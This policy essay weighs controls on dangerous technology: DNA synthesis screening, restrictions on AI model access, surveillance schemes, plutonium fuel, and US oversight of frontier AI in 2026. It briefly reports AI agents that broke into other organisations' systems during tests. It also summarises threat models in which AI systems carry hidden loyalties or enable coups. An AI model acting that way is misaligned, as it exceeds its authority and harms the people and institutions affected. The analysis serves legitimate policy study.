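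### Screening DNA orders

Unlike nuclear law, which began with a ban and became milder, controls on synthetic DNA started from nothing and have become stricter. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that someone might be able to make a virus without a sample of it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups responded with software that checks orders for dangerous sequences. Companies used it voluntarily, and the government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. A framework from 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding. It was to cover sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at first, and later those of 50 or more. The lower threshold would make it harder to evade screening by ordering a virus in short pieces.

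On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, fully effective in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from an approved supplier. The supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also confirm who the customer is, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years, much like Mill's register of poisons. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified service has not approved, with limited exceptions for working offline. An institution that breaks the rules can lose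 its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, sometimes because of a single researcher.

The policy does not apply to people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone. In January, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. The House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027.

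Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies' requests for regulation deserve some caution, because a rule that is cheap for them may drive out smaller competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the risks. But companies that screen carefully also have a legitimate complaint, because they have to compete with others that save money by not screening.

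That complaint explains why voluntary screening, though milder, is not a good enough alternative. It also shows that a restriction can become more proportionate by covering more people. The present policy burdens honest scientists with federal grants, while an attacker can avoid it by paying privately. A law covering all suppliers would burden more people, but it would be far more likely to stop an attack.

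Even a national law would not cover foreign suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the world's more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could spread abroad if foreign companies had to follow them to sell in the United States. Companies that never sell there would not have this reason to screen.

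*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an article from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that four in five suppliers screen and each of these catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the order through. If suppliers only refuse suspicious orders, the attacker can keep trying, and has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the first refusal brings a visit from the police, the chance stays close to 28%. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore nearly as important as catching them.

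Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about speed cameras, which are much less effective if drivers know where they are. But according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Keeping the list secret would leave laboratories guessing how to follow the rules, but publishing it lets attackers see which suppliers are missing. Requiring every supplier to screen orders would be a better solution, because attackers could no longer use the list to find one that doesn't.

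### When to restrict an AI capability

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to deal with misuse late, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because by then people know more about what the user has done. A question about how to break into a network, for example, could come from a criminal or from someone who protects the network. They make an exception for dangers such as nuclear weapons, since almost nothing can protect a city once someone has used one.

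One way to judge a restriction is to multiply two ratios. The value ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is roughly the share of misuse that the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. If the product is more than one, the restriction does more good than harm.

In the earlier example, 10 million people apply to use an AI model, and ten of them are malicious. The screen wrongly refuses 1% of the innocent applicants, or about 100,000 people. If it catches only 90% of the malicious ones, it stops nine attackers and its targetedness ratio is 90. The company could interview everyone the screen flagged. If the interviews are as accurate as the screen, about 1,000 innocent people lose access instead of 100,000, but on average about one more attacker gets through.

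Whether either method is worthwhile depends on the danger. Say that each user gains $1,000 a year from the model, or $100 billion in total over ten years, and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If each attacker has a 1% chance a year of causing one, the expected harm over ten years is $10 trillion and the value ratio is 100. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 billion and the value ratio is 0.01. The last two columns show the product of the two ratios in each case:

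| Control | Attackers stopped | Innocent people refused | If the yearly chance is 1% | If it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the model to everyone | 10 | 10 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| Screen | 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| Screen and interview | 8.1 | 1,000 | 810,000 | 81 |

Only the screen with interviews does more good than harm in both cases. Interviewing 100,000 people at $200 each would cost $20 million, which hardly changes the result. A government that is unsure how great the danger is therefore has a good reason to pay for a careful second check.

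But the control with the highest product is not always the best choice, because the product shows only whether a control is better than nothing. If each attacker has a 1% chance a year, closing the model prevents about $1 trillion more expected harm than the screen alone and costs users only about $99 billion more. Closing it would then do the most good of the three, even though its product is the lowest. The ten-year risk of a catastrophe would be about 10% with the screen and 17% with interviews as well, and many people would find either risk intolerable. So strong evidence of danger can still make a strict measure necessary.

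The accuracy of the screen is also a guess. A bank can test its fraud checks against thousands of past frauds, but nobody has a list of thousands of people who used an AI model to attempt mass murder. A screen might catch everyone on a list of known terrorists and still miss a graduate student with no record. This is a reason to combine checks on users with limits on what the model will do for anyone. The filters that enforce such limits were clumsy in 2023, and Anderljung and Hazell found that one image generator refused to draw Joe Biden in a funny hat. They suggested making filters more precise by looking at a user's behaviour over many requests.

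Anderljung and Hazell also recognised that controlling the model may not be enough. In 2021 two researchers reversed the safety setting of a drug-design program so that it looked for toxic molecules. On an ordinary laptop from 2015, the program designed more than 40,000 of them within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers had built it from public data and software, so others could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell concluded that controls on making the chemicals probably matter more than controls on the software.

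Practice has since moved in that direction for biology. Anderljung and Hazell suggested customer checks and suspicious-order reports, which are becoming conditions of federal funding for anyone who buys DNA, and AI companies want a law on DNA suppliers. Developers have also begun testing, before release, how much their models help novices. But many of the controls that Anderljung and Hazell proposed for AI work only while users reach a model through its developer, and people can now download models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones.

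### When people who are refused find a substitute

In the earlier example, cutting access from 10 million people to 100,000 reduced the ten-year risk from 63% to 1%, but only because the other 9.9 million had no substitute. If half of them find an equally good one, about 5 million people still have the capability, and the risk falls only to about 40%.

The real result could be worse, because someone who plans mass murder will probably search harder than someone who wants help with homework. If nine in ten refused attackers find a substitute, the risk is still about 59%. Most of the people who permanently lose access would then be innocent users who gave up looking.

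Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Suppose a closed model carries a 63% risk of catastrophe over ten years, and an open-weight model matches it three months later. Restricting only the closed model then prevents three months of risk, or about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe.

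Such a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it. Software companies could spend six months finding and fixing flaws before attackers get equally good tools, which is a strong argument for staged release in cybersecurity. Three months would do much less against a new virus, because a country cannot build vaccine factories in that time. A general measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models may also be misleading, since an open-weight model could match a closed one at writing software and still know much less about viruses.

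If the United States tried to close the gap by forbidding developers to publish the weights of dangerous models, the law would probably fail on suitability. It would do little to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers while Chinese companies kept publishing better models. By Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed models. An agreement with China could make the law suitable. DNA screening has an important advantage over restrictions on AI because it can stop a dangerous order whichever model the attacker used.

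### What American law lets a government restrict

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, and their *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines whether these would survive in American courts. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The closest case is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and needed a government licence to share it abroad. A court agreed with him that software could be a form of speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people can read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights are more like the second kind, since nobody can understand an idea by reading billions of numbers. But Bernstein's case set no binding precedent, and a researcher could argue that publishing weights is how scientists in the field share their results.

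Mark and Scher also distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. Making AI research secret, as the government does with nuclear weapon designs, would suppress particular ideas. Courts would presume this unconstitutional unless publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend, even if the First Amendment covers models, as long as the developer gets a fair procedure. Congress would have to pass a law first, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute.

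American law thus favours the same kind of control as republican theorists do, with published rules and a way to challenge refusals. It is also hard to apply to threats that develop slowly. A paper that makes a pandemic virus a little easier to build might contribute to an attack ten years later, and courts could not easily call that threat immediate.

Some states have gone further to protect users. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a government restriction on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if it infringes the rights to property and free expression. The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order that cannot be achieved by less restrictive means, so the state must show that it has chosen the mildest control that works. The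 act defines "computational resources" broadly, to include hardware, software and machine learning.

Montana would probably fail this test if it made every chatbot user register with the police, because a register for a few dangerous fields would be milder. It would have a good case for forbidding people to run a specific model that had guided novices through making a deadly virus. The word "demonstrably" is hard to apply because nobody can demonstrate how likely a catastrophe is before the first one. Requiring proof of that probability would block almost every precaution, but the state could still act if judges accepted good evidence of what the model can do.

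Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota. In January 2026, New Hampshire's legislators rejected a constitutional amendment by voice vote (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2025). It would have declared that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception for compelling interests. Later that month NetChoice (2026), an association of technology companies, testified for an ordinary bill with a test like Montana's. The group presents the bill as a protection for everyone's speech and privacy, but companies that build data centres would benefit too.

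These laws limit only some of those who control access. Montana's act binds the state and its local governments, but it does not override federal law or stop companies from refusing customers. If an AI developer cuts off a Montana user without explanation, the act gives that user no new right to the model.

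## Enforcing the restriction without creating a greater danger

Even a mild restriction needs people with the power to enforce it. How much power they need depends largely on how many failures the public can tolerate. A country can tolerate police failing to stop some burglaries, but it could not tolerate the same failure rate against people who can each destroy a city.

Bostrom finds it plausible that one person in a million would do that if they could, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them tried, police who stopped 99.9% of the attempts would still miss about eight. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

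Watching known suspects would not be nearly enough, because many of the 8,000 would have clean records. Even perfect monitoring of 99% of the world's people would probably miss about 80 of the 8,000. A ban that must never fail therefore leads to monitoring everyone, though nearly everyone is harmless.

This reasoning assumes that the police have nothing to watch except people. Bostrom has in mind a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, as in his "easy nukes" story. But if an attacker still needs something scarce, such as plutonium or DNA from a supplier, the state can monitor its supply and leave most people alone.

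### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

For a technology that requires no scarce inputs, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers.

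Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. If the software raised one false alarm per person every ten years, officers would have to deal with more than two million a day.

The scheme would have to cover every country, because a pandemic could start anywhere. Bostrom likens a state that refused to join, even if it did so to protect a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He adds that, in theory, it would be enough for one superpower to be able to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. Most of the world would then live under a rule it had no part in making, and he accepts that his argument does not require fully legitimate means.

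Bostrom makes a conditional case for the system and does not say that anyone should build it. The strength of the case depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. The case supports only a power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, a state could build the system in advance but leave it mostly switched off. To prevent abuse, Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system runs, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the people who work in certain laboratories.

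Bostrom also concedes that the system carries serious risks. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people who live differently. If a bad government captured the whole world, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

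That is a reasonable reply, but his conditions would be hard to keep. A rule about which acts the system may target does not limit what it can record, and a camera that records someone growing a virus also records who goes to a political meeting. The safeguards also conflict with the need to act quickly, since several independent parties may not agree within hours.

### The dispute over plutonium fuel

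In the 1970s, Americans and Britons had a similar argument about a real technology, nuclear power. Reactors produce plutonium as they run. While the plutonium stays mixed with the other waste, radiation protects it from theft, because a thief would need massive lead containers to move it. The nuclear industry wanted to separate the plutonium and reuse it as fuel. Factories and lorries would then hold a material that people can carry by hand. Inventory checks could not rule out theft, because American regulators allowed an error of 0.5%. A plant that handled 4,000 pounds of plutonium could therefore lose 20 pounds, roughly enough for a bomb, without anyone noticing.

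Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, predicted that protecting this fuel would erode civil liberties. The government would investigate the loyalty of thousands of workers, and use informers and wiretaps against groups that might steal plutonium. One Oklahoma plant had already made workers take lie detector tests, with questions about union membership, contact with reporters and affairs with colleagues. After a theft, the police would have to search by hand, perhaps through a whole city, because instruments could not detect well-enclosed plutonium from a distance. Ayres expected martial law if the thieves threatened to use the plutonium.

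He thought people should object before the first shipment. Once the fuel was in use, each new security measure would look necessary, and no judge would want to be responsible for the loss of a city. He therefore wanted the government to assess the effects on civil liberties before it licensed the fuel, just as it already had to assess the effects on the environment.

The British physicist Brian Flowers supported nuclear power, but he reached a similar conclusion while chairing a royal commission. In *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”*, Flowers (1976) said that an effective security organisation would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and monitor members of the public. It would also need powers to search, and to clear whole areas in an emergency. He worried about what security measures might become over the next fifty years, rather than about those already in place. He recommended that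 Britain not rely on plutonium if it had a reasonable alternative, and that it decide through an open political process.

*The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter that the US Office of Technology Assessment published in 1977, describes three positions in the American debate over plutonium fuel. Some people would have rejected the fuel because they thought protecting it would endanger a free society. Others thought that expanding the safeguards already used at military plants would be enough. A third group would accept the fuel only if the public agreed to live with a small permanent risk of theft. They argued that managers who had to reduce the risk to nearly zero would end up using dangerous methods of screening and spying.

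The third group was right that the standard of safety largely determines how much liberty is lost. But according to the chapter, an outraged public probably would not keep to the bargain after a theft that killed people, and security staff would probably keep asking for tighter measures, as their profession encourages them to.

The chapter also found that the earlier fears rested on inflated forecasts of 2,000 American reactors and more than a million plutonium workers by 2020. By 1977, officials expected that at most 20,000 people would need security clearances in 2000. If companies put the plants that separated plutonium next to the plants that made it into fuel, they would not have to ship it in pure form, and the police would have less reason to watch outsiders.

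In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial plutonium separation in the United States, mainly because he feared that more countries would get the bomb. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium was cheap and the industry did not revive the plan. At a symposium that year, Shattuck noted that several participants expected that commercial nuclear power would not grow, which might make the worry about civilian fuel moot. Nuclear weapons disturbed him more, since making them would produce plutonium anyway.

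In its May 1977 reply to Flowers, the British government accepted most of his recommendations, according to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament. It promised to design security into nuclear plants so that they would need fewer measures that might threaten civil liberties. It also promised to settle a procedure for public debate before deciding on a commercial fast reactor, which runs on plutonium. Some members of Parliament wanted more, and that December the House of Commons debated a motion calling for an assurance that no decision would lead to a plutonium economy without full regard for civil liberties (Hansard, *Nuclear Energy*, 1977).

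Britain never built a commercial fast reactor, but from 1994 to 2018 it ran a large new plant for separating plutonium. France has used plutonium in some of its ordinary reactors since 1987. Neither country has imposed martial law or searched a city for stolen plutonium. This is good evidence against the claim that plutonium fuel would by itself end a free society. It is much weaker evidence of what a government would do after a theft, because nobody is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from either country. The United States may provide another test, since President Trump ordered officials in 2025 to offer surplus plutonium to companies as reactor fuel.

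### Whether some technologies require authoritarian rule

The political theorist Langdon Winner treats the plutonium dispute as an example of a more general problem. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he separates technologies that require a certain kind of authority from those that are merely compatible with it. A dictator could build solar panels, even though many people think solar power suits a democracy because communities can run it themselves. The atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command wherever it exists, because no country can let it behave unpredictably. Winner adds that democracies must try to keep this kind of authority from spreading to the rest of political life.

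He thought plutonium fuel might be more like the bomb. Once a country depended on it, people who objected to the security measures would seem like dreamers. He also thought nuclear engineers were wrong to believe that better designs would remove the social harms. France's experience suggests he was too pessimistic, though he could reply that the guards, background checks and secrecy around its plutonium are part of the harm he meant.

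Controlling DNA synthesis does not seem to require authoritarian rule, because many suppliers can each check their own orders against a shared list. An AI model that people use through its developer needs a gatekeeper, but this could be a company, an agency or several bodies that check one another. If a model with open weights could reliably guide novices to a pandemic virus, anyone could copy it, and a state determined to stop every misuse would have to watch private computers. To avoid that surveillance, the state would have to restrict the model before its release, as with plutonium.

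### How enforcement could cause a catastrophe

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept permanent tyranny. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China changed after new leaders lost faith in the old system. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it or freer neighbour for its people to envy. Surveillance would help it find dissidents, and medicine that extended its leaders' lives would delay a reformer from taking over.

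Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These figures are guesses and deserve the same suspicion as forecasts of human extinction from AI. His reasons are more persuasive. If the worst regimes ended because of outside pressure and changes of leader, an enforcement scheme that removes both is dangerous even if its founders mean well.

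Repression might also increase the number of people who want a catastrophe. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of this group, the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, surveillance could create more people bent on destruction, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

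He supports this with theory and a novel but no data, and there are obvious counterexamples, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which grew up in democratic Japan. But the idea is plausible enough to count against measures that humiliate many people, such as repeated searches of one ethnic group. Those searches could also stop members of that group from reporting a real attacker.

Restricting AI could create a danger much sooner than a world government would. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey only them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

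A rule that reserved the best models for one company and a few officials would create the third situation directly. If they used those models to take over a country, the gatekeepers would themselves be the small group causing a catastrophe. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so its probability is as uncertain as that of an attack with an engineered virus. But political scientists have counted several hundred coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, though very few took place in rich, established democracies. Like the republicans, Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

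### A break-even calculation

Suppose a strict system of control would cut the chance of a small-group catastrophe from 1.0% to 0.4% a decade, but would also make a lasting tyranny more likely. Suppose too that we count the tyranny as half as bad as the catastrophe. The control would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 1.2 percentage points a decade, which is the 0.6-point reduction in catastrophe risk divided by 0.5.

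| How bad the tyranny is, compared with the catastrophe | Added chance of tyranny at which control breaks even |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 2.4 points |
| Half as bad | 1.2 points |
| Equally bad | 0.6 points |
| Twice as bad | 0.3 points |

Someone who shares Caplan's fear of a regime that lasts centuries would probably choose one of the lower rows, at least if the catastrophe is an attack that kills a million people.

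The calculation overstates the benefit of strict control by comparing it with doing nothing. If DNA screening alone would cut the risk to 0.5% and add almost nothing to the chance of tyranny, strict control should be credited only with the further reduction of 0.1 percentage points. It would then break even if it raised the chance of tyranny by 0.2 points, instead of 1.2.

The calculation also treats the two dangers as separate. If Ćirković is right and repression doubled the number of people who want a catastrophe, the remaining risk would rise from 0.4% to about 0.8%, and the break-even figure would fall to only 0.4 points. A catastrophe could also bring about a tyranny, as frightened people demanded protection. If one catastrophe in three led to tyranny, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 points would also reduce the risk of tyranny by 0.2 points, and the break-even figure would rise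 to 1.4 points.

The cameras and the habit of using them might also outlast the danger, which a new vaccine could remove after ten years. The sum leaves out what people lose even if no tyrant ever appears, including their privacy and their independence from whoever runs the system. It also doesn't show who bears these losses, which may fall mostly on an unpopular minority.

Nobody can measure the chance of tyranny any better than the chance of catastrophe. The calculation is still useful because people who support a control must say how much they think it raises the risk of tyranny. An official who says it adds no risk should be able to explain what would stop a bad successor from misusing the system.

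### Safeguards and how they fail

The United States has tried several safeguards on one surveillance programme. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly began to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 the agency relied on a section of the Patriot Act that had an expiry date, and a secret court approved the collection. The public learned of the programme only from a leak in 2013.

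An expiry date helps because supporters of a power have to win a new vote to keep it. But legislators fear being blamed for the next attack if they let the power lapse, and Congress renewed this section several times. Expiry also doesn't remove the equipment and records that already exist. The law should therefore require officials to delete the data and dismantle the system when the power lapses, because the next government could otherwise restart it quickly.

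Judicial review depends on what judges get to hear. Ayres reported that judges refused none of the 816 wiretap applications they received in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. Police may have applied only when they had good grounds, but Ayres thought judges usually asked for only a perfunctory showing. The secret court that approved the phone programme normally heard only the government's side. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled the programme unlawful. Review after the event can work well, but only if someone knows enough to sue.

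The Patriot Act was public, but its text did not tell ordinary readers that officials interpreted it as covering nearly everyone's calls. A government should publish how it interprets its powers and how many people they affect. The reasons it gives can still be empty. In 1976, Flowers complained of "bland, unsubstantiated official assurance" about nuclear power. Numbers are harder to fake than assurances, especially if an outsider checks them.

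Divided control means that no single person can use the system. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt over a decade and a 5% chance of being out of reach in an emergency, independently of the others:

| Who must agree | Chance that corrupt key-holders can misuse the system | Chance that nobody can use it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 10% | 5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14% |
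| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three key-holders to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. But these figures hold only if the key-holders decide independently. If one president appoints and can dismiss all three, the chance of misuse may be close to 10% however many must agree. A legislature, a court and an opposition party would therefore make better key-holders than three departments of the same government.

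Auditors can discover that a programme is being abused or that it is useless. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. But a government can disable its auditors. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum. Some auditors also grow too close to the people they inspect, a danger that *The Non-State Adversary* pointed out in 1977. Fixed terms, separate funding and regular replacement would make both problems less likely.

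The most attractive safeguard is monitoring that reveals only violations. Airport scanners are a simple example, because they find weapons without guards searching every passenger by hand. The DNA-screening service SecureDNA encrypts orders so that it can compare them with its list of dangerous sequences without seeing what innocent customers are buying. Such monitoring removes much of the conflict between safety and privacy, though false alarms will still expose some harmless people.

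A program that searches private computers for instructions for making a virus could just as easily search them for a banned pamphlet. Whoever controls the list of what it searches for decides what counts as a violation. The public may not be able to check that list, because publishing dangerous sequences would help attackers. The law could require several independent bodies to approve every addition to the list, and let auditors test the program with harmless material to see whether it reports anything it should ignore.

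## A worked judgement: United States control of access to frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States government began deciding who could use some of the most capable AI models, and when. It did so without a law written for the purpose, and it did not make most of the rules public.

The first restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities and released it only to a limited group. That announcement set off the government's later steps, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, is a critic of those steps.

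### From Mythos to the August framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Under its terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model or give anyone a right they can enforce against the government in court.

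Ten days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives this chronology; Protect Democracy is a non-profit that is suing the government. Anthropic had to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

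The directive was a private letter telling Anthropic that it now needed an export licence. The Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive. The government let an undisclosed set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

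OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Officials approved each partner individually, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

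On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which several agencies and AI companies work together to find and fix software flaws. The White House did not name the companies or explain the programme's legal basis.

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and went through it with selected companies three days later. They did not publish it, although it appears to be unclassified. An unnamed official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either part of that description. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its employees' access and log every use.

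Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework's text. The government soon released 132 pages of records with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

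The government has since been more open about what it expects of developers. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. In December it agreed dates with the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September. By 31 December each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

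### Whether the review is voluntary

The administration says that developers choose whether to take part and need nobody's approval to release a model, and the order's wording supports this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, describes the system as stopping short of formal licensing. It also warns that the review could miss dangerous models because major developers may decline to join.

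Critics think no major developer could safely decline. The Center for American Progress argues that the June directive was an implicit threat to every other company, and that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom Gao quotes, calls the arrangement "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have required permits under this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow them.

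OpenAI's behaviour is the best available evidence, but it is ambiguous. The company said it did not want this sort of government vetting to become the normal way to release models, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It still agreed to the vetting, two weeks after a competitor had lost two products in an afternoon. It may have agreed out of fear, or because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a full release, which is roughly the reason it gave.

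The critics are right about the pressure, but calling it "licensing" understates the problem in one way. A licensing agency has to make a decision, which an applicant can challenge. A company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal, and the customers who lose access have even less recourse.

### Evidence of danger

The Commerce Department cited national security when it acted against Anthropic. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking what the basis for the action was. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the directive a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts.

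The public evidence supports concern about hacking. AI models have solved the hardest exercise that British testers had built, and attackers are already using AI to work faster. None of this shows that a small group could use Mythos 5 to kill a million people. But it is enough to justify giving defenders a few weeks' head start, which requires much less evidence.

The government is also testing for only part of the danger. The order's benchmark measures hacking, but biology offers a more plausible route to mass death. The framework's reported definition is broad enough to include biological capabilities, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials test for them. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says that in October the task force commissioned a report on AI risk that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and control of the models themselves. That report comes too late to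 justify the restrictions imposed in June, but it could justify better ones.

Some of the alarm in August was about incidents that involved no customers. Shortly before the White House meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Choosing customers carefully would not prevent such break-ins. The reported rules on secure storage and staff access make more sense as a response to them.

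### The liberal test

A liberal would first ask whether a narrower control could have worked. Officials were worried about what Mythos 5 could do in one field, hacking, so the government could have asked Anthropic to block or log hacking requests, or to accept them only from users who identified themselves. If Anthropic had already tried this and the filters had failed, the government would have had a good reason to go further, but it has not publicly argued that this happened.

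Nationality was a poor way to pick out dangerous users. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a Canadian who repaired hospital software would have lost access while an American who wanted to attack a hospital kept it. Anthropic could not check, so everyone lost access. This did not deprive anyone of a basic liberty, because plenty of capable models remained, but it harmed customers such as Legion. A liberal would say the public owed these customers at least some notice, since they had done nothing wrong.

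The restriction on GPT-5.6 is much easier to defend. It delayed a broad launch by about twelve days, and most people had never used the model, so they did not have to rebuild anything.

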